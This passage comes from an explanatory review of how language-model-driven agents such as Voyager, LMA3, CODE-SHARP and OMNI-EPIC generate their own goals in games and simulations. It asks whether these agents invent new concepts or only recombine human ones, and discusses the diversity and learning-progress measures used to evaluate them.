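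GPT-4 had also learned a lot about Minecraft from its training text. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) divides discovery into finding the ingredients, recognising what they are good for, and using the result. To obtain rotten flesh, for example, an agent has to see a zombie, recognise that zombies drop rotten flesh, and kill the zombie. The second step was trivial for Voyager because GPT-4 had already learned it, whereas a new human player would have to work it out.

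They then tested newer models in a game where random letters replaced the names of objects, so prior knowledge didn't help. The agent had to open a set of locked doors. It could collect the keys slowly, or combine the right two parts into a machine that produced any key it needed. Larger models generally opened all the doors more often, but they were less likely to build the machine once they had its parts. This experiment tests how models find a means to a given goal, so it isn't a direct test of goal generation. But it suggests that we shouldn't expect Voyager to make discoveries as quickly in a world its model has never read about.

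### Was this novelty search?

Wang and colleagues write that their curriculum can be seen as "an in-context form of *novelty search*". Novelty search tries many behaviours, measures how different each is from those in an archive, and favours the most different. In its pure form, it ignores whether a behaviour brings the agent closer to any objective.

Voyager somewhat resembles novelty search, since its lists of completed and failed tasks serve as an archive and its prompt discourages repetition. But Voyager doesn't measure how different a task is from earlier ones. It also considers only one proposal at a time, so it can't pick the most novel of several candidates. And GPT-4 judges a task's novelty from its description, before the agent attempts it, whereas novelty search compares behaviours that have occurred.

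The biggest difference from novelty search is that Voyager's prompt contains an objective. GPT-4 has to help the player become the best in the world, partly by upgrading equipment. A first diamond pickaxe clearly serves that objective better than a new way of piling up dirt, whereas novelty search would score the two equally if they were equally unlike what came before.

The items Voyager obtained fit this reading. In all three trials, it acquired an iron pickaxe, an iron sword and a complete set of iron armour. It obtained 105 different items across the trials, 30 of them in every trial. Some of the remaining variety came from the landscape: Voyager obtained bamboo in the trial that took it through a bamboo jungle, and a snowball in the one that began on snowy plains. GPT-4 led the agent along a route that human players already knew, adapting it to the surroundings, so "curriculum" is a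 better description than "novelty search".

### The copper sword

GPT-4 sometimes proposed crafting items that did not exist in the game, such as a "copper sword" and a "copper chestplate". Wang and colleagues list these among the system's hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact). Minecraft had contained copper since 2021, and Voyager obtained copper ingots in all three trials, but the game had no recipes for turning them into weapons or armour.

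That changed on September 30, 2025, when Mojang, the studio that makes Minecraft, released an update called The Copper Age, according to PC Gamer's *After four long years, Mojang is finally making copper useful in Minecraft* (2025). Mojang's *Minecraft Java Edition 1.21.9 The Copper Age* lists a copper sword and a copper chestplate among the changes. Players make both from copper ingots, and Mojang's *The Copper Age* describes copper as an official equipment tier between stone and iron.

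So "craft a copper sword" went from an impossible goal in 2023 to an ordinary one by the end of 2025. Of the reference spaces described earlier, only the game's own list of items had changed. The goal was never new relative to human text, since people made copper weapons thousands of years ago. PC Gamer adds that player-made modifications of Minecraft had offered copper gear "for a while" before the official version. GPT-4 may have read about those modifications, or it may have combined the two words itself. In either case, the goal is at most a new combination of existing concepts.

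GPT-4 could have arrived at the copper sword by combining Minecraft's materials with its types of equipment, so Mojang's update doesn't show that it was creative. The game already had swords made of wood, stone, iron, gold and diamond. The same method also produces items that Mojang did not add. While writing code for Voyager, GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", but the game has only one wooden axe, whatever tree the wood comes from.

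The example also shows a problem with looking for new concepts in a world like Minecraft. If the agent couldn't craft a copper sword after four attempts, Voyager added the task to a list headed "Failed tasks that are too hard", which didn't distinguish items that were difficult to make from items that didn't exist. If GPT-4 had proposed a truly original item, Voyager would have recorded it as a failure too. An agent can only invent items in a world where it can make things the designers did not plan. Minecraft allows this through building, which Voyager's prompt prohibited.

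### What later agents changed

*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) removed that prohibition. It replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that accepts images, and added a screenshot to each prompt so that the agent could inspect its work. The ultimate goal became "to build as many diverse things as possible", and each new structure was supposed to be a small step forward from the previous ones. The prompt kept Voyager's one-phrase task format and gave one example of a good first task, a pole of wooden planks three blocks high.

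In 12 runs of 50 rounds each, the agent completed an average of 2.75 different structures per run, and 39% of its building tasks succeeded. Smyth and Suglia describe the structures as fairly simple, comparable to those they had assigned it in a separate test. In that test, it built a pole in 7 of 10 attempts, a wall in 2 and a working portal in 1. GPT-4o was still unreliable at checking the results, and only two of the four pyramids it approved were correct.

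VoyagerVision had a kind of goal that Voyager lacked, but the agent did not discover it. In Wiggins's terms, Smyth and Suglia changed the rules that define the space of allowed goals, and GPT-4o then explored the larger space. Poles and walls are also very old human concepts. A better builder might have produced something more surprising, so these results are weak evidence of what GPT-4o would have proposed if it could have built anything.

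Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* has a more flexible goal generator. Its designers can give the agent's test results to the Gemini model that sets the tasks, so that the model can focus on skills that need improvement. This makes the goals more useful for training but ties them more closely to the designers' tests. The SIMA team demonstrated this self-improvement in a different game, ASKA. In Minecraft, the agent followed instructions from an existing benchmark and completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories.

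Other recent projects have built on different parts of Voyager. *MineEvolve* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that turns feedback from its attempts into skills and remedies, which it uses to repair its plans. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) presents Buddy, which descends from another Minecraft agent, Mindcraft. Buddy can prompt itself, but game developers direct what it tests. These changes help agents carry out tasks but do little to widen the range of goals they might choose.

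The system in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) gives the language model more freedom. It uses Craftax, a game related to Crafter, and the model writes code that can alter the game's world and mechanics to create new training tasks. The prompt calls for a "new, creative challenge", which can be a situation Craftax's designers never planned but must help the agent solve the original game.

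## Did language-conditioned autotelic agents invent goals their world had no words for?

Language-conditioned agents, which take their goals as sentences, did in a sense invent such goals, but the words came from human text. The best example is LMA3, the kitchen agent whose tidying goal was mentioned earlier. Colas and colleagues list "waste food" among the goals it discovered, although the idea of wasting anything came from ChatGPT and is not in the game's vocabulary. Later agents have mostly become better at choosing and learning goals rather than at inventing them.

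### Where LMA3's goals came from

The agent acts in CookingWorld by giving commands such as "take yellow potato". The game has 143 commands, but only about 30 to 50 are available at any moment, since the agent can't cut anything until it has the knife. Each episode lasts 25 steps and starts with the kitchen in the same state.

LMA3 used ChatGPT for three jobs, each with its own prompt:

- The relabeler received the record of a finished episode and listed up to ten goals that the agent had achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one.
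- The goal generator received the record of the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent had already reached. It proposed a new goal and broke it down into two to four goals from that list.
- The reward function received the record of an episode and a list of goals, and judged whether the agent had achieved each of them. This was LMA3's success check.

The part of the agent that learned was much simpler. For each goal description, it stored the shortest sequence of actions that had achieved it. To pursue a new goal, it replayed the sequences for the subgoals one after another, sometimes cut the last part short, and then tried random actions, favouring rare ones. Colas and colleagues kept the learning simple to save money, since a run of 10,000 episodes already cost about $240 in ChatGPT calls.

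In the first episode the agent had no goals and acted at random. The relabeler then described what had happened, and each description that the reward function confirmed became a goal the agent could pursue later. For the next 4,000 episodes, the agent drew its goals at random from this growing collection, and then it started using the goal generator.

Much of LMA3's goal collection therefore began as descriptions of things the agent had already done, often by accident. For example, if the agent dropped an apple in the trash can, the relabeler might label this as wasting food, and "waste food" would then be available as a goal.

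### Counting the goals

LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes. When Colas and colleagues searched its stored action sequences with a reliable detector, they found that it had also achieved 98% of the 69 ordinary goals on their hand-written list. In two of the five runs, it even completed the recipe in the game's cookbook. However, a version without the goal generator also reached 98%, so we can learn little from this result about the value of proposing new goals.

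The figure of 9,000 counts sentences, not behaviours. To get a better idea of variety, Colas and colleagues borrowed a measure from ecology called Hill numbers, which ecologists use to describe how many species live in a place and how evenly they share it. Here each "species" is the stem of a goal's first word, usually a verb, and p_s is the share of goals that start with stem s:

D^q = (Σ p_s^q)^(1/(1−q))

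The number q controls how much the measure depends on common verbs. When q = 0, every verb counts equally, so D^0 is the number of different verbs. When q = 1, the exponent requires dividing by zero, so we define D^1 as the limit as q approaches 1. This limit is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ p_s ln p_s).

Suppose half of an agent's goals start with "pick", a quarter with "cook" and a quarter with "open". Then D^0 = 3. The entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 0.25 ln 4 ≈ 1.04, so D^1 = e^1.04 ≈ 2.83. This is slightly below 3 because one verb is more common than the others.

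Suppose the relabeler starts writing "grab" instead of "pick up" half of the time. There are then four verbs, each with a share of 0.25, so both measures rise to 4 even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. They can also understate variety, since "put the apple in the fridge" and "put the apple in the trash can" start with the same verb. Colas and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

They also counted unique goals, which one run discovered and no other run of any version did. LMA3 had more of these than its simplified versions, both in total and as a share of its goals. The unique goals were further from their nearest neighbours in an embedding, which represents each sentence as a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. But a familiar act described in an unusual phrase can also count as a unique goal, and distance in an embedding doesn't show that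 a goal needs a new concept.

Some of the goals counted as achieved may not have been. Colas and colleagues checked 100 of the reward function's outputs by hand, and estimated that it missed 9% of successes and accepted 9% of failures. The sample contained 56 successes and 44 failures, so these rates come from about five missed successes and four accepted failures. With the same mix of successes and failures, about 7% of the goals it accepted would not have been achieved. The error rate could well be higher for a goal like "waste food", which has no exact test.

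### Where did "waste food" come from?

The best evidence for invention is that LMA3 had goals nobody could have produced by listing the game's commands and objects. They include "waste food", "refrigerate the yellow apple", "wield the knife", and "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish". Some group objects, such as yellow ingredients, and others involve a preference, such as placing an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter. By contrast, Colas and colleagues argue that the earlier agent IMAGINE, which recombined parts of known sentences, could have produced only nonsense such as "open the parsley" or goals already on the list of 69.

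But the goal generator, the part of LMA3 whose job was to propose something new, contributed little to this variety. The diversity of goals rose only slightly after it came into use. Colas and colleagues found that its more complex goals all involved preparing some kind of recipe, with changes to the ingredients or to properties such as whether the meal was vegetarian or colourful. (One of their published examples, rearranging an apple and a potato in a cupboard, is an exception.)

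They blame the narrowness of the kitchen. That is surely part of the explanation, but the relabeler produced more variety in the same kitchen with the same model. One difference is that the relabeler described episodes that included random actions, so it regularly received combinations of events that nobody had planned. The goal generator had to propose a goal in advance and build it from goals the agent had already reached. Much of LMA3's variety may therefore have come from accidents in the game that ChatGPT then described.

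People also guided the relabeler. In the full version of LMA3, Colas and colleagues replaced 11 simple examples in its prompt, such as "roast a white onion", with more abstract ones, such as "slice and cook an orange ingredient" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". This small change produced a lasting increase in the diversity of goals, a much larger effect than the goal generator had.

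The goals also became more abstract on a measure that counted goals containing words such as "and", "two" or "three", or names of categories such as "ingredients" and "container". But the new examples included "and", "three", "ingredient" and "containers", so a model that simply copied their style would have scored higher. The increase in category names was also small.

But four of the new words, "waste", "wield", "refrigerate" and "tidy", appear nowhere in the published prompts, so ChatGPT must have learned them from its training text. The goals that use these words are new relative to the game's vocabulary, but their concepts already exist in human text.

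The agent itself may also have acquired little of the concept, since the general idea of waste stayed in ChatGPT. LMA3 stored one sequence of actions for "waste food", and it may have stored the same sequence under a plainer description. It could replay that sequence or combine it with others, but it could not work out how to waste a different ingredient.

### Inheriting goals on purpose

Colas and colleagues would not see this as a failure, since they meant ChatGPT to stand in for human culture. Children pick up goals like learning the piano or finishing college from the people around them rather than inventing them, then modify and combine them. On this view, an artificial agent must learn human goals before it can build on them and perhaps contribute new ones to a culture shared by people and machines.

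LMA3 therefore tests only the early part of this research programme. Its results don't show whether an agent that successfully absorbs human goals would later go beyond them.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* gives some reason to doubt that a language model is a good substitute for a culture. It compared 175 people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe. People gradually explored the potions, and different people explored in different ways. Most models either kept brewing one potion they had already solved or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model behaved much alike.

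A culture gets much of its variety from people who want different things. If copies of one model choose roughly the same goals, an agent that learns from that model will acquire a narrower range of goals than a child would. But the models in the experiment chose from six fixed goals, so it doesn't show what they would have invented. The models and prompts also differed from LMA3's.

### How the success check limits the goals

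LMA3 could pursue "waste food" only because its success check could interpret the phrase. Other designs have stricter checks. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced ELLM, in which a language model suggests goals that suit the agent's surroundings. For example, it should suggest chopping a tree only when one is in view, and should never suggest drinking a tree. ELLM compares each suggestion with a caption of what the agent has just done, and rewards the agent if the two are similar.

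Colas and colleagues point out that this restricts ELLM to goals its captions can describe. If the captions never mention waste, the agent will get no useful reward for wasting food, however often the language model suggests it. ELLM is also limited to goals that the agent can recognise from a single moment, whereas LMA3 could pursue goals that unfold over time, such as using the oven twice.

Pourcel et al. (2024), in *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, instead had a language model write each goal as a program that calculates the agent's reward. The model based its proposals on estimates of how difficult and learnable goals were. In preliminary experiments, it produced a higher proportion of learnable goals than a version of OMNI-EPIC adapted to the same kind of agent. Learnable goals are useful for training, but they aren't necessarily new.

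Code can express much more than a template can. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) takes games that people made up for themselves and represents them as programs that combine conditions, specify the order of events and keep score. It then searches for new programs that resemble human games. As with LMA3, the goals are supposed to be novel and human-like.

Unlike ChatGPT's judgement, a coded check always returns the same result for the same behaviour, but a person or model has to decide in advance what should count as achieving the goal. A program can easily detect that an apple is in the trash can. Whether the apple was wasted depends on whether it was rotten, whether anyone was going to eat it, and other things the game may not record. To turn "waste food" into code, the model would have to replace the concept with a narrower one.

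### What does learning progress change?

An agent with thousands of goals needs to decide which ones to practise. Many autotelic agents, like the one in OMNI, favour goals with high learning progress. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define the learning progress on a goal g as the improvement the agent would make by practising it for k more episodes:

LP(g) = P_(t+k)(g) − P_t(g)

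Here P_t(g) is the agent's probability of achieving g after t episodes of training. Nobody knows the future probability in advance, so researchers generally use recent progress as an estimate. Gaven and colleagues also ignore the sign, so that the agent returns to goals it has started to forget:

ALP(g) = |P_t(g) − P_(t−k)(g)|

The table shows how this works for a kitchen agent, with invented numbers. The agent divides its practice in proportion to absolute learning progress.

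| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Absolute learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0% |
| Slice the potato | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Fry the apple | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Open the parsley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The agent ignores the fridge, which it has mastered, and the parsley, which it can't open. In practice, MAGELLAN also chooses some goals at random, so the agent would occasionally try both.

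Estimating success rates is hard when there are too many goals to test. MAGELLAN uses a small language model to predict them from the text of each goal, so practising one goal also updates the estimates for similar ones. Gaven and colleagues tested it in Little-Zoo, a text game about picking up objects and growing plants and animals. They trained agents on 25,000 goals, 80% of which were impossible and only 0.1% of which involved growing carnivores. MAGELLAN was the only method that reached a 90% success rate in every category without experts sorting the goals into groups.

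That is an impressive improvement in choosing goals, but the agent did not invent any of them. Every goal paired an instruction with a starting scene, and came from a set of about 20 million that the game's design had already fixed. Gaven and colleagues also replaced the goals during training with unseen ones from the same set, and found that MAGELLAN could often adapt quickly.

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used MAGELLAN to choose among 17 goals in Crafter and focused on making difficult goals easier to learn. A language model breaks each goal into subgoals, which a smaller network carries out. After they achieve a goal, the smaller network learns to perform the whole sequence by itself, and the language model can then use that sequence as a single step in later plans.

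This is close to one of the conditions in Cao and Yang's definition of a good primitive, which should bring previously unsolvable tasks within reach. After training, HERAKLES succeeded 40% of the time at making a wooden sword, a goal it had never practised. A similar agent that could plan only with elementary actions never succeeded. (That agent was better at making a wooden pickaxe, which both had practised, with a success rate of 75% against 47%.)

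But a skill can make new goals reachable without involving a new concept. "Place table" was on the list from the start, and the agent later became able to treat it as one step. Carta and colleagues state that their goals come from outside the system, and they leave combining the system with a goal generator to future work.

In MAGELLAN and HERAKLES, learning progress affects only which goals the agent practises. It can have more influence if the results go back to the goal generator. In *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026), a language model writes goals as Python programs. Each program contains a success condition, such as having a stone pickaxe, and links to earlier goals that the agent should pursue if it lacks something it needs.

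Another call to the model screens the proposals, and a copy of the agent practises the best ones. A goal enters the archive only if the agent's success rate on it rises by more than five percentage points. The next prompt includes the archive and the failed proposals, so learning progress affects what the model proposes next. In Wiggins's terms, this feedback changes how the generator searches but not the rules of the space, because the model could already write the same Python programs.

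Learning progress can count against a very original goal. If the agent never succeeds during the trial period, its measured progress is zero, whether the goal is impossible or just needs more practice. CODE-SHARP records both as failures, much as Voyager did with items that were hard to make and items that didn't exist. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests, as future work, measuring progress in how well an agent performs after it has had time to adapt to a task, which might keep some of these goals from being counted as failures.

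### A goal at the edge of the light

CODE-SHARP is much better than its predecessors at learning things people consider worthwhile. Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, has 22 predefined achievements, and Bornemann and colleagues removed all references to them from the material they gave the model. CODE-SHARP's median success rate on these achievements was 94.8%, compared with 15.8% for OMNI and 8.1% for ELLM, though it never completed three of them. Like Voyager's item counts, these scores measure progress towards the game designers' goals rather than originality.

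A longer experiment by Bornemann and colleagues gives a better chance to look for original goals. They ran the system for 100 rounds of proposals in a larger version of the game with dungeons and mines, and it collected about 90 goals on average. The goals mostly followed the game's own progression, from simple tools to deeper levels.

The most interesting goals arose in the dark mines. One was to walk to the edge of the lit area. Another was to place a torch there, which moved the edge further out. The agent explored the mine by alternating between these goals, though neither mentioned exploration. Bornemann and colleagues describe behaviours like this as "unexpected and innovative".

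This comes closer to the weak standard than anything LMA3 produced. The system reused the concept of "the edge of the light" to build another goal, and the concept may have made other goals in the mines easier to reach, though no experiment tested this by removing it. The concept still falls short because people have long known that lamplight has an edge and that they can see further by moving the lamp. The model also had the game's source code, which defines how torches work.

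The system's designers also guided it by writing the list of categories it drew from at random to encourage variety. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that agents should eventually formulate problems themselves, for instance by proposing their own benchmark or problem domain. CODE-SHARP chose its goals within a human-built game, and the torches worked as its designers intended.

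## Does writing tasks as code free OMNI-EPIC from human concepts?

Writing tasks as code freed OMNI-EPIC from a fixed set of tasks, but there is no good evidence that it freed OMNI-EPIC from human concepts. In its 2024 runs it proposed ball games, obstacle courses and chores, some of them inventive combinations. It is still a better place to look for new concepts than Voyager or LMA3, because its language models could build a new world for each goal, while those agents chose goals for a world that someone else had built.

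### How the system makes a task

Faldor and colleagues used a simulated robot modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. It can move forward or backward, turn either way, jump, or do nothing. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task at random from the archive and retrieves the archived tasks most similar to it, up to five that the robot learned and five that it failed. It measures similarity with an embedding of each task's description and code.
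2. The goal generator, Claude 3 Opus, receives these tasks and writes an English description of a new one.
3. A second call to Claude 3 Opus turns the description into Python code for PyBullet, a physics simulator. The code defines the objects, their movements, the reward, the conditions that end an attempt, and the success check. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
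4. GPT-4o acts as the interestingness filter, comparing the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive.
5. A neural network learns the task by reinforcement learning, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. It starts as a copy of the network that learned the most similar earlier task.
6. The success check runs. If the robot has failed, a model revises the environment and the robot tries again. The task then enters the archive as learned or failed.

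In a test with 25 tasks, networks that built on earlier ones, as in step 5, had a median success rate of 63.2%, compared with 36.8% for networks that started from scratch.

OMNI-EPIC's archive records each task's description and code, and whether the robot learned the task, but not what the robot did. If the robot did something unexpected, the goal generator would receive no information about it, whereas much of LMA3's variety came from accidents in the game that ChatGPT then described.

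### What the prompts and seeds contain

The goal generator's prompt requires a task that is learnable and interesting. A task counts as interesting if it is novel compared with what the robot has learned, "useful according to humans", creative or surprising. The model may add complexity to an old task or design a "radically novel" one from scratch, and may take inspiration from real-world tasks or video games. The prompt excludes mazes and tasks that involve grabbing, carrying or stacking, because the robot can only push things. Designs must also be harmless and fit human values.

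The filter's prompt has a similar list, but also includes being fun to watch and not being too easy. A task needs only one of these qualities to pass.

These instructions are much looser than Voyager's, and a very strange task could in principle pass as "surprising". But two of the filter's criteria, usefulness and fun, refer directly to human interests, and the suggested sources of inspiration are things people have already made or done.

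The first of the three seed tasks has a rainbow-coloured bridge with two-metre gaps between its segments, the second has a flight of ten stairs, and the third has a ball and two goalposts three metres apart. Each description gives the dimensions, the condition for success, the rewards, and what ends an attempt. In all three, success means getting the robot or the ball to a particular place.

### Two hundred tasks without training

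Faldor and colleagues ran the system for 200 iterations to see what tasks the goal generator would propose over a longer period. They did not train the robot in this run and assumed that it would learn every task.

The resulting tasks include playing one-on-one football, searching for a person in a two-storey building, sorting coloured cubes from a conveyor belt, and kicking a ball through moving gates. Jeff Clune, one of OMNI-EPIC's designers, called the results an "explosion of creativity from so few seeds" in Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*. His favourite task was clearing dishes from the tables of a crowded restaurant.

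The tasks are varied compared with the seeds, and one breaks a rule that all three seeds follow, that the robot can succeed by reaching a certain final position. In "Dodgeball Arena", five launchers fire foam balls at the robot, which succeeds if nothing hits it for two minutes. Success therefore depends on everything that happens during those two minutes. This is arguably transformational novelty relative to the seeds, but human text already describes dodgeball.

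The same is true of the other tasks. Clune could describe each in a few words because people already play these games or do these jobs. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who did not work on the system, told Science News that language models' tendency towards mediocrity might even help, by producing tasks that are "novel but not too novel".

The tasks also show little sign of having moved steadily away from the seeds. Task 176 is to push two balls into two goals, and task 197 is called "Jumping Over Gaps". Both would have looked familiar at the start of the run. Faldor and colleagues chose the published examples by hand to show variety, so these examples should, if anything, make the tasks as a whole look more novel than they were.

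Descriptions can also make a task sound richer than its code. The description of "Construction Site Cleanup" includes a bulldozer that pushes piles of dirt, an excavator that swings its arm, and a robot that has to pick up bricks, scrap metal and planks one at a time and put each in the correct bin. In the code, the bulldozer is a yellow box with no dirt to push, the excavator is a sphere that moves in a circle, and the bins are solid blocks. A piece counts as picked up once the robot has touched it, and as placed once it then touches the right block.

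This helps a robot that can't lift anything, but it also means that the code keeps little of the idea of cleaning up a building site. The robot would actually learn to push boxes against blocks while avoiding two moving obstacles, then return to its starting point. We therefore need to examine the code as well as the description before crediting the system with a new kind of goal.

### A bridge with gaps that also moves

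Faldor and colleagues also carried out five shorter runs in which the robot did train. In the run they describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected 1.

In one line of tasks from this run, the system built on its earlier tasks. The first seed task was a stationary bridge with gaps, and task 1 was a bridge without gaps whose segments moved up and down. After the robot had learned to cross both, the goal generator proposed task 4, which combined them.

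| Task | Distance between platforms | Gaps | Movement of segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 50 m | 2 m | none |
| Task 1 | 20 m | none | up and down, every 2 seconds |
| Task 4 | 25 m | 1 m | up and down, every 2 seconds |

The robot learned task 4 by starting from the network that had learned task 1, which is a sensible way to teach a robot. Task 4 is also a clear case of combinatorial novelty, since both of its features came from earlier tasks.

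Task 1 is more interesting because none of the seeds had a moving bridge. The goal generator soon reused the idea in a task with a goal that slides from side to side. In Ord's terms, movement adds a dimension along which the seed environments did not vary. But Claude 3 Opus had presumably trained on text describing many moving platforms and targets, just as the video models in Ord's example had trained on many videos.

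Failures shaped the tasks too. When the robot couldn't push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks had no box. When it failed an obstacle course, the next course had fewer obstacles.

The reliability of the count of 16 learned tasks depends on the success checks. Faldor and colleagues showed videos of the robot's attempts to 50 people, whose judgements agreed with the checks 72.7% of the time. That is good enough for the system to make progress, but it leaves some doubt about the count.

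The published code shows how such disagreements could arise. In one task, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto the box, and jump on top of the wall. The success check tests only whether the robot is touching the wall, so the robot could pass by driving into the side of it. The check for task 4 is stricter than the description, which requires the robot to reach a platform three metres wide. The code requires it to get within 25 centimetres of the centre.

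### Did the system invent moving platforms, buttons and levers?

The best evidence that OMNI-EPIC went beyond its starting point is that its long run produced moving platforms, buttons and levers, which were not in the seeds.

The case for moving platforms is weak because the goal generator's prompt includes an instruction to be specific about how objects move "if the task involves dynamically moving objects". The prompt also suggests video games as inspiration, and moving platforms are a familiar feature of video games.

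Buttons and levers are a harder case because the example code includes a button-operated boat and a lever-operated door. The model that writes the environment code received examples of this kind. The goal generator's prompt also has a space for "environment code examples", separate from the spaces for learned and failed tasks. But the published settings give an example count only for the code writer, so it is unclear whether the goal generator received any code examples.

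If the prompt included the examples, OMNI-EPIC started with a button, a lever and a vehicle that works much like a moving platform. If it didn't, Claude 3 Opus supplied the buttons and levers from what it had learned in training. Either way, the system didn't need a new concept. A run that removed only the examples and the sentence about moving objects would show how much the prompt contributed. One published comparison used a prompt without that sentence, but the prompt also differed in several other ways because the comparison was testing the requirement that tasks be learnable.

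### What the two measures of progress show

Faldor and colleagues compared OMNI-EPIC with a version that had no archive and with another that had no interestingness filter and whose prompt did not ask for interesting tasks.

The first measure, cell coverage, estimates how varied the tasks are. A program turns each task's description and code into an embedding, then reduces it to two numbers that capture as much of the variation between tasks as possible. These numbers are the task's coordinates on a grid, which has 50 divisions along each side in the main test. Cell coverage is the number of cells that contain at least one task. Two very similar tasks will probably share a cell and count only once.

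OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than either reduced version in the long runs, and the difference remained with coarser grids. Each version ran only three times, so comparing their ranks can't provide very strong evidence. Even if all three OMNI-EPIC runs came out ahead of another version's three, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to divide six ranks between two groups of three.

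The second measure, ANNECS-OMNI, extends an older count whose initials stand for "Accumulated Number of Novel Environments Created and Solved". A task adds one to the total if it meets three conditions:

- It is neither too easy nor too hard for the robot when the system creates it.
- The system eventually solves it.
- A language model judges it interesting compared with the tasks already solved.

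In the five runs with training, OMNI-EPIC's total kept rising and ended significantly higher than those of the reduced versions. Faldor and colleagues call this a "new high watermark" in the search for open-ended algorithms.

The first two conditions are useful, since a system that had run out of learnable tasks would stop scoring. The third adds much less, because OMNI-EPIC had already used a language model to discard uninteresting tasks. A second check of the same kind was unlikely to reject many of the remaining tasks, and it rejected none of those that the robot learned.

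Both measures compare OMNI-EPIC's tasks only with one another or with tasks from its reduced versions. A restaurant and a football pitch can fall in distant cells even though both are familiar. The results support the claim that the archive and the filter increase variety, which Faldor and colleagues designed the measures to test, but they don't show whether any task contains a new concept.

### Darwin completeness

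Faldor and colleagues argue that generating tasks as code could in principle make OMNI-EPIC Darwin complete, meaning able to generate any possible learning environment, because Python is Turing complete. They acknowledge that the 2024 version falls short, since it writes code only for the PyBullet simulator. They propose letting the system modify other simulators or write its own.

With that change, the system could express any computable environment, but we could infer very little from this about which ones it would propose. Similarly, knowing that a keyboard can produce any English novel doesn't help us predict what its owner will write.

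OMNI-EPIC's settings create an unusually wide gap between the infinitely many tasks Python can express and the tasks the goal generator is likely to propose. Faldor and colleagues ran the generator at a temperature of 0, so the same prompt should nearly always lead to the same proposal. The prompt depends on which archived task the system picks at random in step 1. If the archive contains 100 tasks, there are at most about 100 different prompts, and therefore about 100 likely proposals for the next task.

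A higher temperature would allow more proposals but wouldn't make the unlikely ones common. Suppose describing a very original task requires ten unusual choices, and the model makes each with a probability of 1 in 100. It would then propose the task about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

But the archive could change this calculation. Suppose the model can make the ten choices one at a time, and each choice produces a task that enters the archive and appears in the next prompt. Each step would take about 100 attempts, so all ten would take about 1,000. This is why researchers in this field care so much about stepping stones, which are intermediate tasks that make later ones easier to find. It is also the best reason to think that a system like OMNI-EPIC could end up far from anything in its training text.

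Each intermediate task must have code that runs, pass a filter that models human interests, and be learned by the robot or at least fail in a useful way. The filter may reject a task whose value becomes clear only after five more steps. Without such a filter, though, the system would have to search through endless trivial tasks, which was the original argument for modelling human interest. The filter makes the search manageable partly by favouring tasks close to what people already care about.

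The filter rejected only one task in the run described above, so it may not be the main obstacle in practice. Most of the narrowing must have happened earlier, when the goal generator chose what to propose. The prompt's demand for learnable tasks probably contributed. When Faldor and colleagues removed that demand and asked for rich environments with many diverse objects, the robot learned none of the tasks in that run.

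The OMNI-EPIC paper acknowledges that the system's environments might resemble some in its models' training data, but adds that they would still be useful. It cites an online search that found no matches as reason to believe the environments are new. It also conjectures that the goal generator and filter might generalise well beyond human data as the archive fills with the system's own discoveries, but leaves this for future research.

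Clune expressed the same hope to Science News, suggesting that such a system might eventually "depart from its human origins". Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, argued that OMNI-EPIC was not truly open-ended because its language models had learned from human data and no longer changed.

Foerster's second point is not decisive, since an unchanging model can still respond differently to a growing archive. But the conjecture needs evidence that later tasks become less like human ones, and 200 iterations showed no obvious trend of that kind. That may be far too few iterations. Faldor and colleagues also used models from early 2024, which are now well behind the best available, so a similar run today might produce quite different results.

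### What researchers built next

Two of OMNI-EPIC's designers later worked on *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, in which a language model can write code to change the world and rules of an existing game, Craftax, including how much damage an attack does. But the goal of each level is always a combination of achievements already in the game.

The agent trained on the levels scored 48.55 on average, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. When the model could choose goals but not alter the world, the score fell to 42.82, so most of the benefit came from changing the world to make existing goals easier to learn. The designers acknowledge that relying on a fixed game engine "bounds the scope of invention".

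Bornemann and colleagues also used OMNI-EPIC's method in CODE-SHARP, but their language model can't change the simulated world.

Other systems do not depend on an existing engine. In *PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote entire games in JavaScript, each in a single file that a person can play and an agent can train on. All the games in the experiments passed the automatic compatibility tests on the first attempt. *Octax* (2025) describes a similar process for CHIP-8, a simple language once used for games on early home computers. In that process, a compiler's error messages help the model correct its code.

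This provides part of the remedy Faldor and colleagues proposed, at least for simple two-dimensional games. But in both systems the model starts from a description of the game it should write. PlayTrain's results include copies of 24 well-known games, a version of *Breakout* with three balls, and a version of *Flappy Bird* in which the bird falls through a hoop. Truong and colleagues sum up their approach as "What I can describe, I can create", where "I" is the human user. Their approach makes it much easier to turn an idea into a working world, but the idea still has to come from outside the system.

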